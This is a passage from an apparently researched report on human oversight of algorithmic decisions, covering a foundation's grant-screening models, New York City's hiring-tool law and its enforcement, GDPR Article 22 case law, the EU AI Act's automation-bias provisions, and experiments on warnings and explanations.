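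In 2022 the foundation tested the system in the background while the normal process continued. Of 546 proposals, the models unanimously flagged 116, and the reviewers kept 30 of these. The foundation would have removed the other 86, one of which won funding in the normal process. At a success rate of about 5 per cent, a random selection of 86 proposals would have included about four that won funding.

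The reviewers also mistakenly voted to discard a proposal that the models had not flagged and that later won funding. It was one of 13 unflagged proposals that the foundation had mixed in with the flagged ones, and the foundation had told the reviewers about the mix. People who read mostly suspected failures may start to expect failure, even in proposals that no model has flagged.

Both of the lost winners were very different from the projects that usually succeed. The models compare each proposal with past ones, so they can give an unusual idea a low score even if it is good. The reviewers are supposed to catch these errors, but the foundation chose them partly because they knew what kind of project it normally funds. That experience helps them recognise a weak proposal quickly, but it may also lead them to underrate unusual ideas, as the models can.

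The three models are not very independent of each other either, because two are versions of the same model and all three were trained on the same past decisions. Still, requiring all three to agree nearly halved the number of proposals flagged in the test, compared with the 216 flagged by at least one model.

The foundation used the system live in 2023. It flagged 98 of 493 proposals, and the reviewers rescued 35 of them, or 36 per cent. The rules encourage this high override rate, since one doubtful reviewer is enough to rescue a proposal and a mistaken rescue only adds an extra peer review. Of the 35, one reached the interview stage and none won funding. The other 63 never went to peer review, so the live system, unlike the trial run, cannot show how many of the removed proposals would have succeeded.

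Such errors may also affect later years. The foundation plans to retrain the models every year, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect to put removed proposals in the bottom class of the training data, even though peer reviewers never scored them. If the system wrongly removes an original proposal, the models may learn to reject similar ones.

At a workshop after the test, the reviewers worried that knowing an algorithm had flagged a proposal would prejudice them against it. The foundation replied that hiding the flag would force them to do a full review, which would defeat the purpose of the screen. Some reviewers also doubted that the screen was worth the trouble. In 2023 it spared the peer reviewers about 13 per cent of the proposals, but two people first had to look at each of the 98 it had flagged.

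Applicants could not appeal when the paper appeared in 2024. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues regard this as the main point of concern, because the two reviewers check proposals only superficially and have an incentive to accept the algorithm's recommendation. An appeal would give a rejected applicant's proposal another reading, which the screening rule does not provide once the models and both reviewers agree to discard it. The foundation still combined an algorithm with two human evaluators for the call that closed in November 2025, according to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants.

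## What happened when New York City defined covered hiring tools by their weight?

New York City regulates hiring software that carries enough weight in a decision, but few employers have published the required audits. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers tools that use machine learning or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring and promotion. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using it. The penalty is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day.

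The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups. In an example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*, a tool selects 52 per cent of White applicants and 44 per cent of Black applicants. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an "impact ratio" of 0.84. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

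Another example in the notice is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" and has a ratio of 0.58 for one group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no particular action whatever the audit shows, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

Employers may therefore give a tool as much weight as they like, provided they meet these duties. The law limits AI influence only if employers reduce a tool's weight to avoid the duties.

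### The weight test

The department's rule explains what "substantially assist or replace" means. A tool falls under the law if the employer does any of the following with its score, ranking or recommendation:

1. relies on it alone,
2. gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or
3. uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

The test applies to early screening as well as the final choice. If an employer uses only an AI score to choose whom to interview, the tool falls under the law even if people make every later decision.

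Suppose an employer gives an AI score a weight of 30 per cent, an interview 25 per cent, a work sample 25 per cent and experience 20 per cent. The law covers the score because it has the largest weight. If the employer moves five points from the AI score to experience, all four criteria have a weight of 25 per cent and the law no longer applies.

The exempt AI score may still decide most close cases if it varies more than the human marks. In the earlier university example, the standard deviation was 20 points for the AI score and 4 for each human mark. With those spreads and four independent criteria (the AI score and three human marks), the AI score accounts for 89 per cent of the variation in the totals. If the scores also follow bell curves, the applicant with the higher AI score wins about 79 per cent of the time when the AI score and the combined human marks favour different people.

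If the spreads are reversed, the AI score with a 30 per cent weight accounts for only 2 per cent of the variation. The law would then cover a tool that hardly affects the result and exempt one that usually decides it.

Deference can also push an exempt score over the threshold without changing its stated weight. If the assessors move their marks a quarter of the way towards the AI score, as the university's markers did, the AI score's real weight rises from 25 to about 44 per cent, more than twice that of any other criterion.

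### Objections to the rule

Critics pointed out many of these problems while the department was drafting the rule. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital rights group, warned that an employer could give several AI tools equal weight so that none of them qualified. In testimony for the New York Civil Liberties Union, Schwarz (2023) made the same objection with an example of two tools. In either case, software could determine the whole result without an audit, unless the city treated the combined total as a single output.

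Comparing a tool with the next largest criterion also produces odd results. The Center for Democracy & Technology noted that the rule might exempt a tool weighted at 40 per cent but cover one weighted at 15 per cent, depending on how the employer divided the remaining weight. Data & Society, a research institute, raised similar cases in a letter included in the department's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. The table applies the second part of the test to some examples.

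| Weight of the AI score | Weights of the other criteria | Does the weight test cover the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25%, 25%, 20% | Yes |
| 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | No |
| 30% | 30%, 25%, 15% | No |
| 20% | Eight criteria at 10% each | Yes |
| 49% | 51% | No |

As the third row shows, an employer can keep the tool's weight unchanged and still escape the duties by raising another criterion to the same weight.

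Most employers don't have weights as clear as these. A recruiter typically sees a score on the same screen as a CV and forms an overall impression. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, told the department that very few organisations measure how much a tool contributes to a person's decision. It also said it was unclear how anyone could verify that a person had contributed. BABL AI, which audits algorithms, said employers could claim an exemption simply because recruiters had other information.

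Data & Society also argued that people follow algorithmic scores "the vast majority of the time" when their organisation encourages them to trust the computer. This was true in Poland's job centres, where clerks almost never changed a profile, but not of the judges in Utah who rejected about half of the bail recommendations they saw. The claim is too broad, but the objection holds even if only some recruiters defer, as many participants did in the University of Washington hiring experiment. An employer cannot tell from its hiring policy how much its recruiters defer.

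The US Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, wanted the city to delete the second and third parts of the test, so that the law would cover only tools that employers rely on exclusively. It argued that the draft rules would make it harder for businesses to consider large numbers of applicants. ADP, a payroll and human resources company, welcomed the narrow definition because it would keep the law from affecting "supplemental uses" of machine learning.

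The hospital group NYU Langone Health objected to the ten-day notice period in a comment on the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 jobs in a year, or about 29 for each job, and said it could not process them effectively without data analytics. At that volume, one biased tool could affect hundreds of thousands of applications.

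The city gave little explanation for its choice. Its first draft also covered tools that an employer used to "modify" a conclusion, but the second draft, in December 2022, covered only those used to "overrule" one. The department said it made the change "to ensure greater focus". Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, asked it to restore the missing words and remove the comparison of weights. The department did neither, and it did not explain in its statement of reasons why a tool should have to outweigh every other criterion. It did widen its definition of machine learning in response to complaints that the definition was too narrow.

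Data & Society wanted the law to cover every algorithmic scoring system, whatever weight the employer gave it. That definition would be much harder to evade, but it would remove employers' legal reason to keep a tool's weight low. Which definition is better depends on whether the aim is to find bias or to limit AI influence. Local Law 144 is mainly about bias, which a tool can introduce at any weight, so the broader definition would have suited it better.

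### A search of 391 employers

A few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues tested how easily a job seeker could find the required documents (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They trained 155 students to search employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students checked 391 employers, chosen mainly from those that had hired Cornell University graduates.

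| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs in New York City | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures do not show that 95 per cent of the employers broke the law. An employer for whom the students found no audit may use no hiring software, may have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or may have posted an audit where the students could not find it. Other employers may have broken the law, for example by using a covered tool without having heard of the law, or by hiding an audit. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers emailed to applicants.

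Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. They blame the discretion the rule gives employers. Two companies can use identical software and have different duties because one says it gives the score less weight. Nobody outside the companies can check this, and the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt.

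Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have reduced a tool's weight to stay below the threshold, which is the intended effect of a cap. Others may have kept their existing process and described it in a way that put it outside the law. An outsider cannot tell the two groups apart, so the study cannot show whether the threshold reduced AI influence.

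There is better evidence that the law led a few employers to stop using the tools. One company in the survey said it used them elsewhere but had dropped them for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers were avoiding them, even though the city was not enforcing the law. The law required only audits and notices, but it had the effect of a ban for these employers. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the law does not require employers to check human recruiters for bias.

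Publishing an audit also carries a legal risk, because a low impact ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case, which might cost the employer far more than the city's penalties. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation every day. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits they found were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools fell below that level, and some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published audits may therefore make hiring software look fairer than it is.

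A longer search, described in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), took hundreds of hours and found more audits, 116 in 44 reports by November 2024. About 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, had an audit. More than 98 per cent of these companies use software to track job applications, but this software does not always score candidates, so the difference between the two figures does not measure how many companies broke the law.

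### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

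All 32 companies had already published bias audits. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department took the companies' names from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The possible violations concerned matters such as audit quality, auditor independence and how the company had posted the results. The comparison is good evidence that the department's checks were weak, but it can't be used to estimate how many employers wrongly claimed to be exempt, because those employers would have published no audits and so would not have been on the lists.

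The department relied mainly on complaints to find other violations, and the complaints system hardly worked. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public information line, and 75 per cent never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even with a working system, the weight test would be hard to enforce through complaints, because applicants rarely know that software has scored them and cannot see how much the score counted.

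The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first argument is weak because the department had few ways to find such evidence. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to use interviews, demonstrations of hiring tools and reviews of system documents. But it refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported.

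Interviews could reveal that an employer claims to weigh several factors but in practice rejects everyone below a certain score. A software demonstration is less useful for this because it shows the output, and the output's weight depends on how recruiters use it. To measure that weight, the department would need hiring records or a trial that withheld the score at random.

The city does not appear to have changed the weight test since the Comptroller's review. The final rules the department issued in June 2026 concerned sick leave, according to the employment law firm Epstein Becker Green. In July 2026 the department's page on the hiring rule still listed the 2023 version as the adopted text. In a legal overview published that August, Cunningham and Witt (2026) presented the Comptroller's review as the main development in New York City.

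New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (Local Law 25 of 2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. The study could help settle whether the weight threshold limits AI influence if it compares how much weight employers say they give a score with how often recruiters choose someone the software ranked low.

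## When does the law treat human involvement as real?

Under several laws and court rulings, a signature is no longer enough to prove that a person made a decision. They require meaningful human involvement, which means that a reviewer must have the competence, information, time and power to change the outcome. Some of these rules concern how far the decision depends on the software's output, while others concern what the reviewer does or whether the reviewer has the training and authority for the job.

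Suppose a lender uses software to assess personal loan applications. In one year the software recommends refusing 100,000, and an employee has to confirm each refusal. Staff confirm 98,000 and approve the other 2,000. Formally, a person has made all 100,000 decisions.

### How far the decision depends on the output

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Refusing a loan can be such a decision. An organisation may fully automate such decisions only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must also let the person ask for a human reviewer, give their side and contest the result.

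In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder to argue that an employee's click on "confirm" keeps a decision from being "solely" automated. The case involved the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The company described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it only supplied information on which lenders based their own decisions.

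The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The ruling was also meant to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's step counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender usually could not.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the ruling in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* and conclude that a decision can count as automated even when the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise. This depends on whether the earlier output was decisive, which the court assessed by considering the whole process of granting a loan.

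If the lender buys its scores from a credit bureau, the ruling applies directly, and the bureau may owe applicants an explanation. If the lender runs its own software, a court would first have to decide whether the same reasoning applies within one company. Laux and Ruschemeier's reading suggests it does.

A confirmation rate of 98 per cent looks very much like "almost all cases", but staff might have refused the same people without the software. The lender could test this by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of the applications its software would refuse. If staff still refuse 96 per cent of those, the software changes few decisions. If they refuse only 70 per cent, the recommendation accounts for 28 of the 98 percentage points, and the lender would struggle to argue that its decisions do not draw strongly on the software. Article 22 does not require such a trial, and a lender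 that expects the result to count against it has little reason to run one.

If the lender lost this argument, it would not necessarily have to change its software. It could claim that automation was necessary for the loan contract, and then offer human review to people who ask for it.

The contract exception may soon become easier to use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the proposal, an organisation could rely on the exception even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An April 2026 compromise, explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition but includes a similar clarification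 about contracts.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament had not yet adopted one (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

An American court set a similar limit on risk scores seven years before the SCHUFA ruling, but with a weaker way of checking it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The risk tool COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when ruling out probation and sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the score because its method was a trade secret.

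The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use such scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They also may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that courts may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

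The trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. The judge may well have been right, but people are bad at identifying what influenced them, and reasons written after the judge saw the score cannot establish what he would have decided without it.

If the lender had to pass only this test, its staff could record a second reason for each refusal, such as a low income or a missed payment. They would find one in most files, because the software bases its recommendation on the same facts. The lender could then comply without changing any of its decisions.

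China's Supreme People's Court also relies heavily on the judge's formal responsibility. Under its 2022 guidance on AI in the courts, AI may not replace judges, its output is for reference only, and judges can stop using it at any time. The people who make a judgment remain responsible for it. The guidance also encourages courts to develop software that warns when a judgment departs from those in similar cases. If a judge's superiors can see these warnings, the judge may follow the usual result to avoid having to explain a different one. The guidance applies only to courts, but for loans and other important decisions, China's 2021 privacy law lets people refuse a decision that an organisation makes solely by automated means.

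Colorado has chosen to regulate influential software even when a person makes the final decision. Its 2024 AI law covered any system that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, meaning that it helped make the decision and could alter the outcome. Before that law took effect, legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026 and then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law covers technology whose output materially influences decisions about matters such as loans and jobs, and it lets people ask for human review of an unfavourable decision.

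Colorado's threshold is lower than New York City's weight test, under which an employer can avoid the law by giving another criterion equal weight. In Colorado, the lender could not avoid the law just by having an employee confirm each refusal. It would have to show that the recommendation made no material difference, and the hidden-recommendation trial would be the best evidence of that.

### What the reviewer does

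A court can also examine the reviewer's work. Uber closed the accounts of drivers in the UK and Portugal after its software detected possible fraud. It said that employees in Kraków investigated such cases and that two had to agree before it removed a driver permanently. In 2021, a district court accepted that people had made the decisions.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, describing the human involvement as not much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and the drivers never got a chance to put their case to those employees. The court therefore treated the dismissals as automated decisions under Article 22.

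The ruling left Uber to prove that its employees had done real work, which matters because drivers cannot see what happens inside the company. Even when two employees sign off, the second is unlikely to catch what the first missed if both see only the fraud signal and neither speaks to the driver.

The GDPR does not define how much human involvement is enough, so each court must decide for itself. The UK and California include a test in their rules.

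| | When human involvement counts | What follows if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | No definition, so courts examine the process | Prohibited, with three exceptions |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | When it is "meaningful", considering among other things how far profiling produced the decision | Usually allowed, with information, a chance to object and human review on request |
| California: rules on automated decision-making technology | When the reviewer understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision | Allowed, with advance notice, an explanation on request and usually a right to opt out |

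The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. The new rules are looser than the EU's, because an organisation now needs one of the three exceptions only if it uses sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. The Act does not list what a reviewer must do, but ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office has long advised that reviewers should weigh the recommendation, consider all the data behind it and have the authority and competence to reject it.

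In the UK the lender could therefore keep its software even if it lost the argument about meaningful involvement. It would have to tell applicants about the automated decision and give those who objected a proper review. Only some of the 98,000 would object, so a small team could spend much longer on each case. This might help those applicants more than a quick check of everyone's file, but it would not help people who accept a wrong refusal.

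California's definition is the most specific about the reviewer. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a person's decision, but California's privacy agency dropped that part in 2025. A tool now falls outside these rules if its reviewers meet the three conditions, however much it influences their decisions. Most consumer lending is outside the rules anyway, because California's privacy law exempts data that a federal financial privacy law already covers. The three conditions are still useful for checking the lender's process.

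Suppose four employees review the 100,000 recommended refusals, each working seven hours a day for 220 days a year, which gives them an average of 3.7 minutes per application. If their screen shows only a score and a standard reason, they would fail California's test because they have no other information to analyse, and they would probably fail in the Amsterdam court too. They have a much better case if they can open the application and the credit report, know what the score measures and can approve a loan without asking a manager. Staff might confirm 98 per cent of refusals in either situation.

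Careful reviewers can also be strongly influenced. Suppose the lender hires more staff, who spend 15 minutes on each file and weigh everything in it. The trial might still show that, without the recommendation, they would have approved more than a quarter of the people they refused. Their work would meet California's definition, but under the SCHUFA reasoning the lender would still be drawing strongly on the software.

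Neither the UK's nor California's test requires the lender to show that its reviewers make better decisions than the software alone. The EDPS sets a higher standard in its briefing, which is not legal guidance. The EDPS counts oversight as meaningful only if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions. A diligent employee with enough time and authority would still not meet this standard if they replaced good recommendations with bad ones.

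### Whether the overseer is equipped

The EU's AI Act sets conditions for human oversight before anything goes wrong. It classifies most AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops such a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, stop the system and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

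These duties will not apply to the lender until 2 December 2027. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found nothing in the drafting history to explain why it names only this one, and they doubt that awareness alone can achieve much.

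One problem is that the Act gives the duty only to the provider, when the lender needs it too. The provider controls the software's screen and instructions, but the lender decides how many files its staff must clear each day and what happens to employees who disagree. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read Article 26 together with Article 14, so that deployers such as the lender must also address the causes of automation bias under their control. This reading is plausible, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

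Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider must check whether its warning about automation bias works, because Article 14 demands *effective* oversight. On their reading, it is not enough to add a sentence to the manual, which overseers would read once or never. Their interpretation would make the duty much more useful, although the evidence on whether warnings work is mixed.

A violation would also be hard to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, and a court could not tell from one wrong refusal whether an employee deferred to the software or made an honest mistake. Psychologists detect the bias by comparing many decisions, usually in an experiment, and repeating the lender's process under test conditions would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials or look for decisions made suspiciously fast.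 The lender's records would help, since experts could learn more from the timing of 100,000 decisions than from the timing of one.

Even with good records, the experts need to know which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software that selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which is below the provider's 80 per cent fairness threshold. An overseer may still conclude that the selection was fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind the provider or the overseer to that threshold. People who disagree about the right outcome will find it hard to agree that bias led someone away from it.

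Lending has a clearer measure of success than hiring, because borrowers either repay or do not. But the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

The only warning in Article 14 is against trusting the software too much. A provider could comply by making overseers doubt good recommendations as well as bad ones, and the lender and its customers would be harmed by the resulting mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have accepted this because they preferred some human error to a shift of power to machines. The two scholars would prefer the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including the tendency to reject good advice. That would fit the evidence better, since the doctors in Campagner and colleagues' studies were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice.

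Some systems can avoid Article 14. The Act exempts certain software in sensitive areas if it poses no significant risk. Software may qualify, for example, if it only looks for unusual patterns in decisions that people have already made and is "not meant to replace or influence" them without proper review. The provider assesses the risk itself. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer to software whatever its makers intended. The exemption would not help the lender, because the Act always treats a system in these areas as high-risk if it profiles individuals. But a lender could avoid Article 14 by using a formula too simple to count as AI under the Act. Laux and Ruschemeier think SCHUFA's own system is probably that simple, in which case a score could determine who gets a loan without anyone having to meet Article 14.

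An inspector applying Articles 14 and 26 to the lender would want to find out whether staff know the software's error rates, what training they received, and whether the lender penalises them for approving a loan that later goes bad. The lender's 98 per cent confirmation rate would be little help. The lender could do well on all three points and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this can happen even when an organisation trains its overseers and makes them aware of automation bias.

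### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed tools?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that rules of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that most people cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them. The policies still make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial tools, because the promise of a human check creates a false sense of security. When a tool fails, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

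In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court knew that the method behind COMPAS was secret, that nobody had completed a study of its accuracy for Wisconsin's population, and that some research had raised concerns about racial bias. It let judges keep using the scores but required court reports to warn them about these faults. The court found the faults tolerable because judges had discretion, although it had no evidence that judges could correct for them.

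Green wants to replace this trust in individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would have to produce evidence that they could do the job. The public could then examine the proposal before the agency adopted the tool.

One reply is that people sometimes catch serious errors, as Allegheny County's child-welfare staff and Michigan's fraud reviewers did. Ending human review in Michigan without improving the software would have left more people falsely accused. But many of the findings Michigan's staff reviewed were still wrong, and the Allegheny staff had advantages that reviewers elsewhere may lack. Both cases fit Green's demand for evidence about the particular reviewers and tool.

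Correcting errors is only one reason to involve people. A loan officer who cannot improve on the software's predictions may still explain a refusal, hear from an applicant that a debt belongs to someone else, and pass on a complaint. Green's criticism has less force against a rule with these aims, as long as nobody presents the loan officer as a safeguard against bad predictions.

The Uber ruling and California's definition now make it harder for a company to present rubber-stamping as a human decision, which answers part of Green's criticism. But a company can meet both tests by hiring qualified people and giving them time, without finding out whether they catch the software's mistakes.

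Institutional oversight can also be ineffective, as New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law showed. An agency short of staff or technical knowledge might approve weak evidence as readily as a tired reviewer approves a bad score. Green's proposal still has an advantage, because it requires evidence before the tool affects anyone, and outsiders can read that evidence.

Green wrote about governments, and private lenders do not normally submit their software for public review. A financial regulator could still ask for the same kind of evidence. The lender might begin with the 2,000 people its software would have refused but its staff approved. If they repay as reliably as other borrowers, the staff are finding good customers that the software missed. The lender would have to approve a random sample of the other 98,000, and accept the losses, to learn how many more good customers are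 among them.

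## Which measures make people check the advice?

No measure has reliably made people reject wrong advice while still accepting good advice. Warnings and explanations are easy to add, but their effects are weak or inconsistent. People who record their own judgement before seeing the advice defer less, but they also seem to use good advice less.

Suppose a reviewer at first disagrees with an AI system on 200 of 1,000 files, and the system is right on 160 of those and wrong on 40. If the reviewer switches to the system's answer half the time, switching corrects 80 errors and introduces 20, a gain of 60 correct decisions. A measure that halves all switching leaves 40 corrections and 10 new errors, so the gain falls to 30. A measure that halves only the mistaken switches raises the gain to 70. Both measures halve the number of times the reviewer follows wrong advice, so a researcher who reports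 only that number cannot tell the harmful measure from the useful one.

### Judging first and slowing down

The most direct way to get an independent judgement is to have people record one before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with other kinds of "cognitive forcing", which adds a delay or an extra step so that people think before they accept an answer. Their 199 online participants chose which ingredient to replace so that a meal had fewer carbohydrates. Some gave their own answer first, some had to wait for the AI's advice, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced this reliance.

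Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record provisional findings before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The extra step did not make them slower.

This looks like people anchoring on their own first answer. Anchoring could also explain why the doctors in Campagner and colleagues' studies, who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the advice, usually stuck to it when it was wrong. Judging first therefore seems to reduce reliance on advice in general. An organisation can avoid some of the anchoring by sending disagreements to a second person, as in the procedure Berger and colleagues simulated, but this takes more staff time. The procedure also needs software that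 locks the first answer, because otherwise busy reviewers can enter anything and change it once the advice appears.

Requiring extra effort from people who disagree with the system can backfire. Beck and colleagues' participants corrected fewer figures when they had to type in the correct figure. Jovchevski and colleagues instead want software to make it harder to accept advice. They propose "reflection machines", which prompt users to think again about a decision, and "defeaters", which give them reasons to doubt a recommendation. But a system that raised doubts about every recommendation would have the same weakness as the experimental devil's advocate.

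### Warnings about errors

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments with a simulated medical task. Participants classified images of fictional tissue by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI system gave a recommendation for each of the first 60 images. It was wrong about one kind of image, with a 60–40 mix of cells, all ten times it appeared. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

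In the first experiment, some participants learned that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others learned that 80 per cent were correct. In the other two experiments, the warning was a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

| Experiment | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 13% (told "20% wrong"), 20% (told "80% correct") | 29% | – |
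| 2 (198 online participants) | 17% | 30% | – |
| 3 (243 online participants) | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The percentages are participants' error rates on the images the AI got wrong. The second and third experiments used the same warning and nearly the same task, but the warning made a clear difference in one and no significant difference in the other. In the third, the AI's advice raised the error rate by about 31 percentage points, and the warning reduced that increase by only three points.

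Most participants already knew that the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80 per cent of those who used it said they had noticed errors, whether or not they had read the warning. Those who noticed errors estimated the error rate at about 20 per cent, close to the true rate of 17 per cent. A general warning adds little to what such people know. The students in Skitka's flight simulator also followed most of their aid's wrong instructions despite a warning. Telling people which kinds of case the system gets wrong might be more useful, because they would know when to check, but Vicente and Matute did not test this.

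Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising a system's error rate instead of its accuracy. Their evidence for this is weak, because the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant. They also conclude that warnings help stop people from picking up an AI's bias and repeating it later. In the third experiment, after the AI was switched off, participants who had read the warning misclassified 15 per cent of the images the AI used to get wrong, compared with 24 per cent for unwarned participants and 6 per cent for people who had never used the AI. The warned group did not do significantly worse than the people who had never used the AI, but it did not do significantly better than the unwarned group either.

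The warnings did not seem to make people reject correct advice. However, people hardly needed the AI for such an easy task, so the experiments cannot show whether warnings would discourage people from using advice they do need.

### Explanations

An explanation may show that a recommendation rests on a mistake, but it can also make a system look more competent than it is. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more willing to accept advice, but no more accurate. Vicente and Matute report that a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined many experiments, found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

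Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for the reason by asking 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer. On average, participants changed one right answer to a wrong one and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones, so the advice did slightly more harm than good.

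People who found the AI's reasoning clearer tended to trust it more and to hold it more responsible for the outcome. Both attitudes were associated with following more wrong advice. Among people with similar trust in the AI and views about its responsibility, those who found the reasoning clearer followed less wrong advice. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations help people spot errors but also encourage them to leave the judgement to the AI.

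This conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. The researchers decided who received an explanation, but not how clear people found the AI. People who already trusted the AI may have been more likely to find its reasoning clear. The correlation between receiving an explanation and giving up right answers was only about 0.1, small enough to be due to chance. The experiment does not establish that explanations made people follow more bad advice, and it gives no sign that they helped.

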